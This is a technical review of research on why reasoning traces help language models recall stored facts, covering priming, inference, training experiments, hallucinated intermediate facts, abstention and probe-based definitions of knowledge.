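The researchers trained the writer on multi-hop questions but also tested it on three sets of mostly single-hop ones. The table shows accuracy for two models. All the methods had access to the retrieved facts.

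| Model | Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Direct answer | 28.7% | 51.6% | 18.0% |
| | Chain of thought | 28.3% | 51.2% | 17.8% |
| | Recitation | 34.8% | 57.4% | 19.8% |
| | Trained cue facts | 30.8% | 54.0% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct answer | 30.8% | 50.9% | 19.6% |
| | Built-in reasoning | 33.8% | 60.1% | 22.3% |
| | Recitation | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.5% |
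| | Trained cue facts | 31.3% | 59.7% | 21.8% |

Qwen2.5-7B, which has no built-in reasoning mode, gained nothing from an ordinary chain of thought but improved when it recited a passage. This suggests that what a model writes matters, and that some models don't write useful facts unless told to. Qwen3-8B's built-in reasoning did slightly better than the trained cue facts on all three sets, so its traces may already contain equally useful cues. In a second stage, VAKE trains the writer to reason and answer by itself. This raised Qwen3-8B's scores to 37.4%, 62.3% and 22.5%, which included the study's best score on TriviaQA and a tie for the best on PopQA.

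VAKE separates cues from answers less carefully than the fact-list experiment does. The researchers removed the answer from the retrieved facts, but the reward encourages the writer to state it in the facts it adds. When the writer does so, the second model only has to copy the answer.

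## Other explanations and what training on recall shows

Extra computation and factual priming could both help a model retrieve a stored answer. A trace could also raise accuracy without making retrieval easier. The model might use the trace to work out the answer from other facts, or the trace might lead to more varied guesses. The model may also list candidate answers and check each one, which uses stored facts but does not need them to act as cues.

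### Working out the answer from other facts

If traces helped mainly by breaking questions into parts, questions with several parts should gain the most. Gekhman and colleagues tested this using SimpleQA-Verified's labels for questions that take several steps or require reasoning. They called a question complex if it had either label and simple otherwise, then compared Ω, their summary of the gain from reasoning, for the two groups. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interval for complex questions included zero, so it is unclear whether reasoning helped with them at all.

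This is only weak evidence that the two groups gain equally. The set has just 97 multi-step questions, so the intervals are too wide to rule out a sizeable difference. The groups may also differ in how obscure their facts are, and the researchers note that a proper test would need a simple and a complex version of the same question. It matters more that simple questions gained at all, since they can't be broken into parts.

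However, a model can take several steps to answer a question that needs only one. For example, a model that has never stored who the tenth king of Nepal was can still list the kings in order and count to the tenth. The labels describe the question, so they don't show whether the model answered it this way.

Calderon and colleagues point out that inference relies on other facts, so it should work whether or not the model has stored the answer. GPT-5 mini offers the best comparison, because it failed to encode 17% of the WikiProfile facts, more than any other model in the study that was trained to reason. Judging by the detailed results, reasoning recovered about 52% of the facts it had encoded but did not know directly, and about 19% of those it had not encoded. If inference worked equally well on both kinds of fact, it would account for about 19 of the 52 percentage points.

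That estimate is too high if the encoding prompts missed some stored facts, and too low if a model that lacks a fact also tends to lack the related ones.

### Combining facts without writing them down

Gekhman and colleagues found few deductions in the traces they read, but a model could also combine facts internally while it writes. Multi-hop questions that models have to answer without writing intermediate text show how well they can combine facts this way.

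In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked questions that combined two facts, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in. The models had been trained on such questions about 450 other couples, and were tested on 243 couples whose facts they had seen only separately. They recalled the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

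The order of the layers could explain some of this. If a model identifies Russ's spouse in layer 20 but stores her birthplace in layer 10, it can't look up the birthplace in the same pass. Writing her name down lets it start again from the first layer. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs of facts would be in the right order by chance, and the models should have answered about half the questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama to learn the marriages in its early layers and the birthplaces in later ones, but this did not help.

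The same models often succeeded when one of the two facts came from their original training. After learning that a certain Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, they could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. They also succeeded when both invented facts had appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues therefore warn that tests with invented facts can understate what models can do, because fine-tuning is an unusual way to learn, while tests with real facts can overstate it, because some document may already state the combined answer.

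In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt combined real facts in ways that few documents would state, such as asking which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46% of the two-hop questions and 18% of the three-hop questions without filler, and 60% and 34% with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. Filler raised Claude Opus 4's score on two-hop questions from 17% to 31%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions, although newer models can chain more facts.

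Gemini 3 Pro has no official way to turn reasoning off, so Greenblatt supplied the start of its reply and marked a response wrong if it came back with reasoning. Greenblatt estimates a just under 10% chance that unreported reasoning greatly inflated the score.

Writing helps much more on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of the multi-hop questions right. When it had to answer at once, it did worse than Opus 4, although it could recall 99.7% of the individual facts. When the prompt repeated the problem along with tables of the facts, it answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly without writing, so it could follow the steps. The hard part seems to be retrieving one fact from the weights and then using it to retrieve another.

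Ravfogel and colleagues offer their proof about chains of relations as one explanation of why a trace helps recall. The proof applies to single-hop questions only if the model derives the answers from other facts. It may do this when the answer is a position in a list or a date that other dates narrow down. This is less plausible for EntityQuestions, because few other facts imply who wrote a given book or married a given person.

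Filler makes the question harder to settle because it helps models combine facts internally, so some of its benefit on SimpleQA-Verified could also come from hidden inference. A cleaner test would teach a model isolated, invented facts that it could not infer from anything else it knows. If writing a trace still improved recall of those facts, inference could not be the reason.

### More varied guesses

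A model might give the same wrong answer eight times out of eight with reasoning off, but two right answers and six different wrong ones with reasoning on. In this case, it is sometimes right only because it guesses more widely, which Calderon and colleagues call response diversity. Response diversity can raise the chance of at least one correct answer, but it can't make a model give the same correct answer nearly every time.

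To test for it, they measured how many questions each model could answer at different levels of reliability. If a model gets $c$ of $n$ answers right, its estimated success rate is $s = c/n$. The chance that a new batch of $n$ answers would include at least $m$ correct ones is one minus the chance that it would include fewer:

$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \binom{n}{i} s^{i} (1-s)^{n-i}$$

A question counts at level $m$ if this chance is above 50%. Suppose a model gets three of eight answers right. Its chance of getting at least one right in a new batch is about 98%, so the question counts at the lowest level. Its chance of getting at least four right is about 35%, so the question doesn't count at that level.

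For six models trained to reason, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, reasoning increased the number of questions that counted at every threshold, from one correct answer in eight to nearly all correct. More varied guesses can't explain this. In the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, which were only prompted to think step by step, reasoning raised the number at low thresholds and reduced it at high ones, as expected if it makes guesses more varied. GPT-4.1, also without built-in reasoning, became slightly more reliable.

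The contrast suggests that a trace helps recall more when training has taught the model to use one. Calderon and colleagues are cautious about this conclusion because the models also differ in size, data and other training.

The test also barely detects success rates below about 10%, because it uses only eight answers per question. The gap that Gekhman and colleagues found at 100 tries comes mostly from questions below that rate, so varied guesses could still contribute to it. Calderon and colleagues also don't include Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the filler and fact-list experiments, in their list of models that became more reliable. But its single-try accuracy rose in those experiments, so varied guessing probably doesn't fully explain its improvement either.

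### Listing candidates and checking them

Gemini 2.5 Flash often lists candidate answers in its traces. For example, a model asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk might name several Manchester bands, recall where each one first played, and pick the one that fits. This makes the task more like recognition, which is easier for models than recall.

Checking should work especially well on reverse questions. Of the facts that larger models did not know with reasoning off, Calderon and colleagues found that the models missed 40–50% only on the reverse questions. In those cases the model can already answer the forward question, such as where Oasis first played, so it can check the band once it has written the name. Reasoning did help GPT-5 most on reverse questions, as we would expect if the model checks its answers. But priming could also explain this result if naming other Manchester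 bands makes Oasis easier to recall.

Checking differs from priming in that it requires the right answer to appear in the trace before the model settles on it. Gekhman and colleagues' main fact lists left out only statements that linked the answer to the question, so they could still contain the answer. Their stricter lists, with no fact that mentioned the answer, also beat filler, which supports priming. But their experiment can't show how much checking adds, because they left isolated names out of the lists from the start. The model therefore never saw a bare list of candidates, which may be the most useful text for checking.

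A direct test would give the model lists of names without any facts about them. One list would contain the right answer among plausible wrong ones, and another only wrong ones. If the first list worked as well as a full trace, the model would need little more than candidates to choose from. If the second list also helped, the names would be acting as cues. None of the experiments so far makes this comparison.

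Models may not be good at checking candidate answers. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B continue from many possible first characters, it was usually more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one. However, unlike a model that writes a trace, it could not write down facts about each candidate.

### Training a model to answer directly

All of these explanations assume that the intermediate text does something the model could not do without it. Yang and colleagues tested whether training could improve recall without that text. They used reinforcement learning on three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to give a short answer immediately. For each question, the model produced five answers, and training made the correct ones more likely relative to the wrong ones. They removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question,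 so the models could not improve by memorising answers.

The table shows accuracy before and after training, taking the most probable token at every step.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% → 69.9% | 30.2% → 46.4% | 23.5% → 31.4% | 5.4% → 4.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.9% → 65.9% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 3.6% → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.4% → 59.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% | 17.0% → 22.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

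The average relative gain across all twelve results is about 27%. Without SimpleQA, where training made no meaningful difference, it is about 36%. On the other three sets, training helped more than asking the untrained models to think step by step. It also helped larger models, raising the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions.

Some of the improvement may come from how the models phrase their answers. Another language model graded the answers for both the training reward and the test. In a sample that people also graded, it accepted 45 of 100 answers before training and 59 of 100 after, while the human graders accepted 56 and 64. The automatic grader wrongly rejected more answers before training than after, so its scores rose by 14 points and the human scores by only 8. The sample is too small for an exact correction, but more than half of the gain seems to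 be real. Models trained on one set of questions also improved on others, except where SimpleQA was involved, so they did not just learn the style of one test.

### Answers that never appeared in 128 tries

Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers per question from each model before training, to see which failures the training would fix. On Natural Questions, training fixed about half of the failures where 9 to 16 of the 128 answers had been correct. It also fixed 6–13% of the failures where none had been correct.

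The model may still have been able to produce the missing answers, since an answer with a 1% chance per try has about a 28% chance of never appearing in 128 tries. Some of these repairs could also be grading errors, if the model had already been giving the right answer in a form that the grader rejected.

Questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 tries made up about 18% of the training set, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full improvement. Training on the same amount of data from questions that the model usually got right produced only 31%. During training, a model gets about 40 tries at each question. A correct answer with a 1% chance on each try would come up at least once for about a third of such questions, and each success makes the answer more likely the next time.

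The test questions asked about facts that the training questions didn't cover, so the models must have learned something more general than the training answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training shifted probability towards correct answers the models already had, and taught them no new facts. Their pass@k results support this. With one or two tries, the trained models did as well as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. By 256 tries, most of the gap between the trained and untrained models had closed.

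In Gekhman and colleagues' results, the advantage of reasoning often widened as the number of tries increased to 100. Taken at face value, the findings suggest that training on direct answers helps a model give, in fewer tries, answers it would eventually give anyway, while reasoning also produces answers it would hardly ever give directly.

The two results are hard to compare because Yang and colleagues used smaller chat models and mostly easier questions. Untrained models may catch up sooner on easy questions because there is less left to find. Training can also make a model's answers less varied, which lowers its score over many tries. Direct training achieved almost nothing on SimpleQA, the original version of the set on which reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k. But those small models initially got only about 4–5% of the questions right, so the training had few correct answers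 to reward. Testing both methods on the same model and questions would show whether the contrast is real.

### Training a model that writes first

Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning and let it write a trace. They rewarded only the final answer, so the model was free to write whatever helped. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, and by 2.1 points on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions. Its 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant.

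The TriviaQA result may be somewhat inflated because its training and test questions share some facts. Yang and colleagues removed about 5% of the test questions for this reason, even though they trained on only 10,000 questions. The gain on Natural Questions is stronger evidence that the model's recall improved in general.

After training, the average trace grew only from 94 tokens to 107, and Ma and Hewitt could not find a consistent improvement in the reasoning itself. One would expect a visible improvement if recall depended on elaborate reasoning. In many cases where only the trained model was right, it gave the correct answer earlier in the trace. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the right trace for recall is whatever gets the model to produce the fact, even if the trace doesn't make sense to a reader.

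Another explanation is that training mostly improved the model's ability to retrieve facts, and the trace contributed little. The models that Yang and colleagues trained without traces gained 6 to 11 points on TriviaQA, about as much as GPT-OSS-20B gained with traces. Forcing the trained GPT-OSS-20B to write an empty trace would help decide between the explanations. If it kept its improvement, better traces would not be the cause.

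What the model writes could still matter. Ma and Hewitt also fine-tuned the original model on its own traces that had led to correct answers. This raised its accuracy by 3.7 points on TriviaQA and 0.8 on Natural Questions, much less than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning may have found more useful traces, even if people can't see what makes them better.

### What the training results leave open

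The models that Yang and colleagues trained wrote nothing before answering, so they had no filler text, no cues and no candidate answers to check. They gave only their most probable answer, so more varied guesses could not have helped. They could have combined facts internally, but models of that size are poor at it. Many of the facts they recovered were probably already stored and became easier to retrieve directly after training.

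This means that a trace is not the only way to reach facts that a model fails to give directly. Some of the benefit of reasoning may therefore come from unequal training. If developers mostly reward correct answers that follow a trace, a model gets less practice recalling facts without one. Training a model equally on factual questions with and without a trace would show how much of the gap remains.

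Answers that a model almost never gives directly are the hardest to explain this way, because direct training has not yet produced a similar advantage when the model gets many tries. For those answers, the explanation with the best experimental support is that writing related facts helps the model recall the answer. Checking candidate answers could be just as important, but this has not been tested. Inference probably helps with some questions, and varied guesses may widen the gap when there are few possible answers, as with dates.

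## False intermediate facts and other ways recall gets worse

A model writes the facts in its trace from the same weights that failed to give the answer directly, so some of those facts will be false. For example, if a model listing the kings of Nepal leaves one out, the tenth name on its list will be the wrong king. Even irrelevant text sometimes lowered accuracy in the experiments with GPT-2 and T5.

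### Checking the facts in a trace

Gekhman and colleagues checked Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, using up to 100 traces per question. They reused the lists of facts from the priming experiment, which leave out statements that give away the answer, so a wrong answer did not automatically count as a false fact. The same model then checked each fact separately with web search and marked it correct or incorrect, or gave no verdict if it was too vague to check.

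The researchers called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. They left out traces that contained no facts or that they could not verify. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model gave the right answer after 41.4% of clean traces and 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Some of the labels may be wrong. The checker had instructions to mark a fact incorrect if it found no supporting evidence, so it could have marked a true but obscure fact as false. The researchers checked 20 labels by hand and found no mistakes, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of 10%.

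Question difficulty is a bigger problem for these figures. A model that knows little about a subject tends to write false facts about it and get the answer wrong, so there would be a gap even if the false facts had no effect on the answer.

### Comparing traces for the same question

Gekhman and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They used questions with at least 10 traces of each kind, and dropped those that the model always got right or always got wrong. For each remaining question, they plotted the success rate after hallucinated traces against the success rate after clean traces. If false facts made no difference, the points would scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, which the researchers interpret as a lower success rate after hallucinated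 traces.

However, sampling noise can also push the slope below 1. Each success rate is an estimate from a limited number of traces, and random errors on the horizontal axis flatten a fitted line. Suppose that false facts have no effect, that each question has $n$ clean traces, and that the true success rates $p$ range evenly from 0 to 1. The expected slope is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]/n} = \frac{1/12}{1/12 + 1/(6n)} = \frac{n}{n+2}$$

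The numerator is the real variation between questions, and the denominator adds the variation due to chance. The slope would be 0.83 with 10 clean traces per question and 0.96 with 50. Chance alone could therefore produce slopes like those in the study if most questions had close to the minimum number of clean traces. If most had many more, chance would probably explain only a small part of the result.

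The average difference between the two success rates would be a better measure, because random errors in individual questions tend to cancel out. The team's experiment on selecting traces gives a rough idea of how large that difference is.

### Selecting traces with correct facts

Gekhman and colleagues simulated a system that used only traces whose facts were all correct. Averaged over the same questions, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

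Much of this gain came from choosing traces that contained any facts, which requires no fact-checking. Further restricting the choice to traces with only correct facts added 1.1 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 1.4 on EntityQuestions. If a third of the traces with facts for each EntityQuestions item contained a false one, the 1.4-point gain would imply that traces with only correct facts did about 4 points better than those with a false one. Without controlling for question difficulty, the gap was 39 points, so most of it probably reflects differences in difficulty. The effect could still be larger on questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, because the average includes questions that it always gets right or always gets wrong.

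Selecting traces this way requires an outside fact checker. A model that has written a false fact from memory may well confirm it from memory too, so the researchers used web search. But a system that can search the web could look up the answer directly. Gekhman and colleagues suggest instead training models with rewards for correct intermediate facts, so that developers would need the checker only during training.

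### Whether false facts cause wrong answers

A model may settle on a wrong answer first and then invent facts to support it, so even a real gap between traces for the same question would not show that false facts cause wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues describe a case like this in GPT-OSS-20B, which had to recall when an AI association had honoured a researcher. With little reasoning, the model considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. With more, it suggested 2005, mentioned the man's CV and a list on the association's website, neither of which it could consult, and ended up "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong.

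Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias in people. They also report that when the model reasons for longer, wrong answers come up earlier as a fraction of the trace. On SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort traces were over eight times as long, so the wrong answer appeared after roughly three times as many tokens. The percentage fell because the model wrote much more after first mentioning the wrong answer, which it kept repeating.

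The number of facts in a trace could also explain some of the gap. If each fact has a 5% chance of being false, a trace with two facts has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with ten has about a 40% chance. Models may also write more when they have trouble answering. GPT-OSS-20B's traces were about four times as long on trivia questions it got wrong as on those it got right. A false fact may therefore be partly a sign that the trace was long and the question was hard for the model.

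Editing the traces would help settle whether false facts in them cause wrong answers. Researchers could replace one true fact in a clean trace with a false one of the same kind and length, then have the model answer again. As a control, they could replace the same fact with a different true one. They could also correct the false facts in hallucinated traces and count how many wrong answers disappear. It would be useful to separate false facts that point to a particular wrong answer, as a missing king does, from those that don't.

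### Correct answers that thinking overturns

A trace can also lead a model away from a correct answer it would have given directly. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* measured how often this happened to Qwen3 models on TriviaQA. In the 8-billion-parameter model, thinking corrected wrong answers on 11.7% of questions but made right answers wrong on 7.5%, or about one in seven of the questions it answered correctly without thinking. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 10.2% and 6.3%.

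In one example, the model was asked which country administers Christmas Island. It correctly answered Australia when it responded directly, but when it wrote a trace, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

Some of these reversals are due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question even in the same mode. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in either mode, it will appear to lose a correct answer a quarter of the time and gain one just as often. Running the same mode twice would show how many reversals happen by chance. The net gain of about 4 points for each model is more reliable than the separate figures for gains and losses.

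The researchers also trained models to avoid these losses. For each question, the model produced six answers with thinking and two without, and the training compared each answer's reward with the average of all eight. Answers with thinking therefore received less credit on questions where direct answers did better. Across six sets of factual questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy with thinking rose from 27.6% to 29.6%. The same kind of training without the direct answers raised it only to 27.9%.

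### More right answers and more wrong ones

Reasoning can increase both right and wrong answers if it makes a model decline fewer questions. The share of questions that a model answers wrongly is

$$\text{wrong answers} = \text{share attempted} \times \text{error rate on attempted questions}$$

so it can rise even when the error rate falls. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, found an example of this with questions about the video game Minecraft. Without access to any documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 69.9% of the answerable questions with reasoning off and 95.9% with it on. Its accuracy across all of these questions rose from 23.8% to 38.5%. Its error rate on the questions it attempted fell from about 66% to 60%, but its wrong answers rose from about 46% to 57% of all questions. (These figures are approximate because partly correct answers got half credit.)

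Turning reasoning on produces more wrong answers in some models and fewer in others. In Zhao and colleagues' results on SimpleQA, wrong answers rose from 29.1% to 48.1% of questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fell from 24.5% to 14.9% for GPT-5.

Longer reasoning also has mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by over 15 percentage points when its average trace grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. GPT-OSS-20B's rose by 25 points, and 95% of the new wrong answers were on questions it had declined at lower effort. xAI's Grok-3 mini gave 4.4 points fewer wrong answers when it reasoned for longer, but in 93% of the cases where a wrong answer disappeared, the model had declined to answer. In these models, longer reasoning mostly changed how often they answered. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting right, wrong and declined answers together.

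They also give a mathematical reason why extra attempts often fail. If the weights contain no information about which of $m$ equally likely answers is correct, a trace can't supply any, and the model's error rate must be at least

$$1 - \frac{\log 2}{\log m}$$

For 1,000 possible answers, that is about 90%, regardless of the trace's length. The limit is much less restrictive for facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly, and a trace can help with those.

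### Failing to admit ignorance

A model should decline to answer when it lacks the necessary information. Thakur and colleagues tested this with 300 questions about features documented after 31 March 2025, when their collection of Minecraft pages ended. They gave the questions to 13 models without documents. Turning on thinking significantly reduced how often 8 of the models declined to answer, and did not significantly increase it for any model. The rate fell by an average of 14 percentage points across all 13 models, and from 45.0% to 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

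In just over half of the lost admissions, the models denied that the thing in the question existed rather than guessing. For example, Qwen3-32B, with thinking on and only older pages to consult, was asked how much protection copper horse armor gives. It replied that this was not a recognised item and would provide 0 armor points. The armor gives 4 points, but the game's developers added it later. A model can't know whether an item has appeared since its training, so Thakur and colleagues did not count denials as admissions of ignorance. When they did count them, their findings about thinking changed. Thinking also had almost no average effect when the models could consult the older pages, although its effect on individual models varied.

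Reasoning models also make up information about things that have never existed. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, asked models about invented terms and events, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and the "Battle for Wagner". Reasoning models often fabricated information at higher rates than smaller general-purpose models did, but giving them a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate. This suggests that their training may matter more than the length of their traces.

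*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also attributes the problem to training. It compared reasoning models with ordinary chat versions of the same models and found that the reasoning models had a larger gap between performance on answerable and unanswerable questions. But its unanswerable questions left out necessary information, and detecting this is different from detecting that a fact was never learned.

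It is unclear whether a trace makes errors easier or harder to spot. In the example about the AI association, the trace would probably mislead a reader, because the model's stated confidence grew without new evidence. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are especially poor at judging whether their answers are correct, while *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* argues that they are better at this than ordinary models. *Answering the Wrong Question* also presents a method that uses the trace to decide when a model should decline to answer, and reports an average accuracy gain of 8.7%. Traces may therefore contain useful signs of error even when the model's stated confidence is unreliable.

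### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

There is less evidence that too much reasoning makes recall itself worse. Very long filler lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores, but Zhao and colleagues found that longer real reasoning traces mostly left accuracy unchanged. The clearest declines come from tasks where the model must use information in its prompt.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B questions about Wikipedia excerpts. Its accuracy rose from 90.8% at low reasoning effort to 94.3% at medium, then fell to 92.7% at high. Accuracy also fell by 1.6 points between medium and high effort when the researchers replaced the names and numbers in the excerpts with invented ones. Both declines were statistically significant, but the model still did better at high effort than at low. The researchers varied the effort only for the two GPT-OSS models.

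Whether extended thinking helps can also depend on the type of question. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on situations described in the prompt. Extended thinking reduced errors about what the description contained, from 2.8% to 1.1% for Sonnet and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus. But it increased errors about cause and effect, from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. The study suggests that predicting what will happen next gives a model more chances to invent plausible steps.

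Reasoning can also make it harder for a model to copy information from its prompt. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, gave small open models a long table of numbered entries, each with a random string. The prompt either gave the number of the entry to copy or posed a mathematics problem whose answer was that number. With prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode copied the right string 72.9% of the time when it was given the number, but 53.4% when it had to work it out. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 80.6% to 27.1%.

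Math errors explain little of this. Whitecross and Rahimi took cases where the model had solved the problem, stopped it just before it copied the string, and supplied the correct number and the start of the entry. Llama still produced the right string only 40.7% of the time. They suggest that the reasoning text distracts the model from the original entry.

A long trace could similarly make it harder for a model to use a fact it wrote early on, but this experiment did not test facts recalled from the weights. Training can largely fix the copying problem. Whitecross and Rahimi trained Qwen2.5-7B to pause during its reasoning and copy passages word for word, while software blocked any token that did not match the earlier text. On shorter prompts, its accuracy at finding entries after reasoning rose from 23.0% to 97.6%.

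## What it takes to say that a model knows a fact

Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man as Nepal's tenth king when it answered directly, but the right one after it wrote intermediate text. Whether it already knew the answer depends on what counts as knowing. Researchers use at least five criteria, and a model can meet some of them but not others for the same fact.

### Five verdicts on one fact

Suppose Ida Morvane wrote a novel called *The Lantern Tax*. (The author, the novel and all the numbers in this example are made up.) A researcher tests one model in five ways and gets these results:

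| Criterion | Result | Does the model know the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| One correct direct answer | Its most probable answer is another author, Jon Harsk | No |
| Correct answers across phrasings and directions | Right in 3% and 5% of tries when asked for the author in two wordings, and never when asked for the novel | No |
| Correct after a trace | Right in 70% of tries | Yes |
| Correct in at least one of k direct tries | A 26% chance of a right answer in 10 tries, and 95% in 100 | Probably not at k = 10, almost certainly at k = 100 |
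| A probe ranks correct answers above wrong ones | Morvane scores higher than seven of eight wrong authors | Mostly, or no if she must beat all eight |

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, trace the practice of accepting one correct answer as knowledge to a 2019 study, which counted a model as knowing a fact if it could complete a sentence like "The capital of Germany is". This is easy to test, but they point out that a model may complete that sentence with Berlin and a reworded version with Hamburg. Calderon and colleagues require correct answers in several wordings and in both directions, which avoids counting a fact as known because of one lucky wording. But under this standard, a model that can name the author of every novel but can never name the novel when given the author counts as knowing none of these facts.

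The other three criteria are easier to meet for a model that has trouble with direct questions. Two of them let the model write a trace or try more than once. The last uses a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from the model's internal vectors, so the model doesn't have to produce the answer.

### Knowledge that a model does not express

The most careful use of a probe as a test of factual knowledge is a study that Gekhman led a year before *Thinking to Recall*. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above plausible wrong ones. Let $S(q,a)$ be a score that uses the model to rate answer $a$ to question $q$, and let $P$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. Knowledge for that question is the share of pairs in the right order:

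$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a,\tilde{a}) \text{ in } P \text{ with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})}{|P|}$$

The full definition averages this over all phrasings of the question, but the study used only one phrasing per question to save computation. A stricter measure, $K^*$, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

How much a model knows depends on the score used. External scores use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, while internal scores can also use its hidden vectors. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

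The study compared three external scores with one internal score:

- The probability that the model generates the answer when given the question.
- The same probability, adjusted for the answer's length.
- P(True), the probability that the model labels the answer correct when it reads the question and the proposed answer together.
- The output of a linear probe that reads the model's hidden vector for the question and answer and estimates the chance that the answer is correct.

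The team tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had a larger model grade them. For the 64% of questions where the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it by hand.

The probe gave a higher average $K$ than the best external score for every model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at judging a proposed answer than at producing one.

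One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. There were two correct candidates, Volvo and Volvo Buses, and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The generation probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight.

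This example also shows that a perfect ranking can require very little. The probe gave "Volvo" a score of 0.080 and the wrong answer "BMW Group" 0.065. None of the six candidates scored above 0.5, so the probe would have rejected them all if it had been used to classify each answer separately. A random ordering would put both correct answers on top one time in 15.

### Answers that never come out

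For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. But for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. This fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a direct probability below 1%.

Chance is unlikely to explain this result for questions with many candidate answers. The study's grading figures imply over 200 distinct wrong answers to a typical question about a spouse, so a random ranking would put the right person first less than 0.5% of the time. Chance is a more plausible explanation for questions like the one about the bus, which had only four wrong candidates.

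The same experiment shows how much the choice of criterion can affect how many facts a model is said to know. The models' most probable answers were right for 21% of the questions. For 44%, at least one of 1,000 sampled answers was right. The answer the probe picked from the samples was right for 24%, or 32% when the researchers first added the correct answer wherever the models had not generated it.

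The probe's total includes answers that the model never produced in 1,000 tries and excludes many that the model did produce but the probe failed to pick out, so it is not just a stricter version of the 44%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the answers the probe missed were lucky guesses.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues suggest that a trace helps a model express this hidden knowledge. The two studies used different models, so it is unclear whether traces recover the same answers that a probe ranks first. Running both tests on one model would show this. Calderon and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may be able to state facts that seem accessible only through its internals if it gets the right context. This remains possible because the definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every external score, and the study could try only three.

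### Whether a probe finds knowledge or creates it

A probe learns from answers that researchers have labelled right or wrong, so its success might come from that training rather than from the model's knowledge. The probe in *Inside-Out* is unlikely to have learned the facts themselves. *Inside-Out* trained it on 2,000 questions and removed any that overlapped with the test, and a linear classifier cannot store whom a person is married to if that person never appeared in its training.

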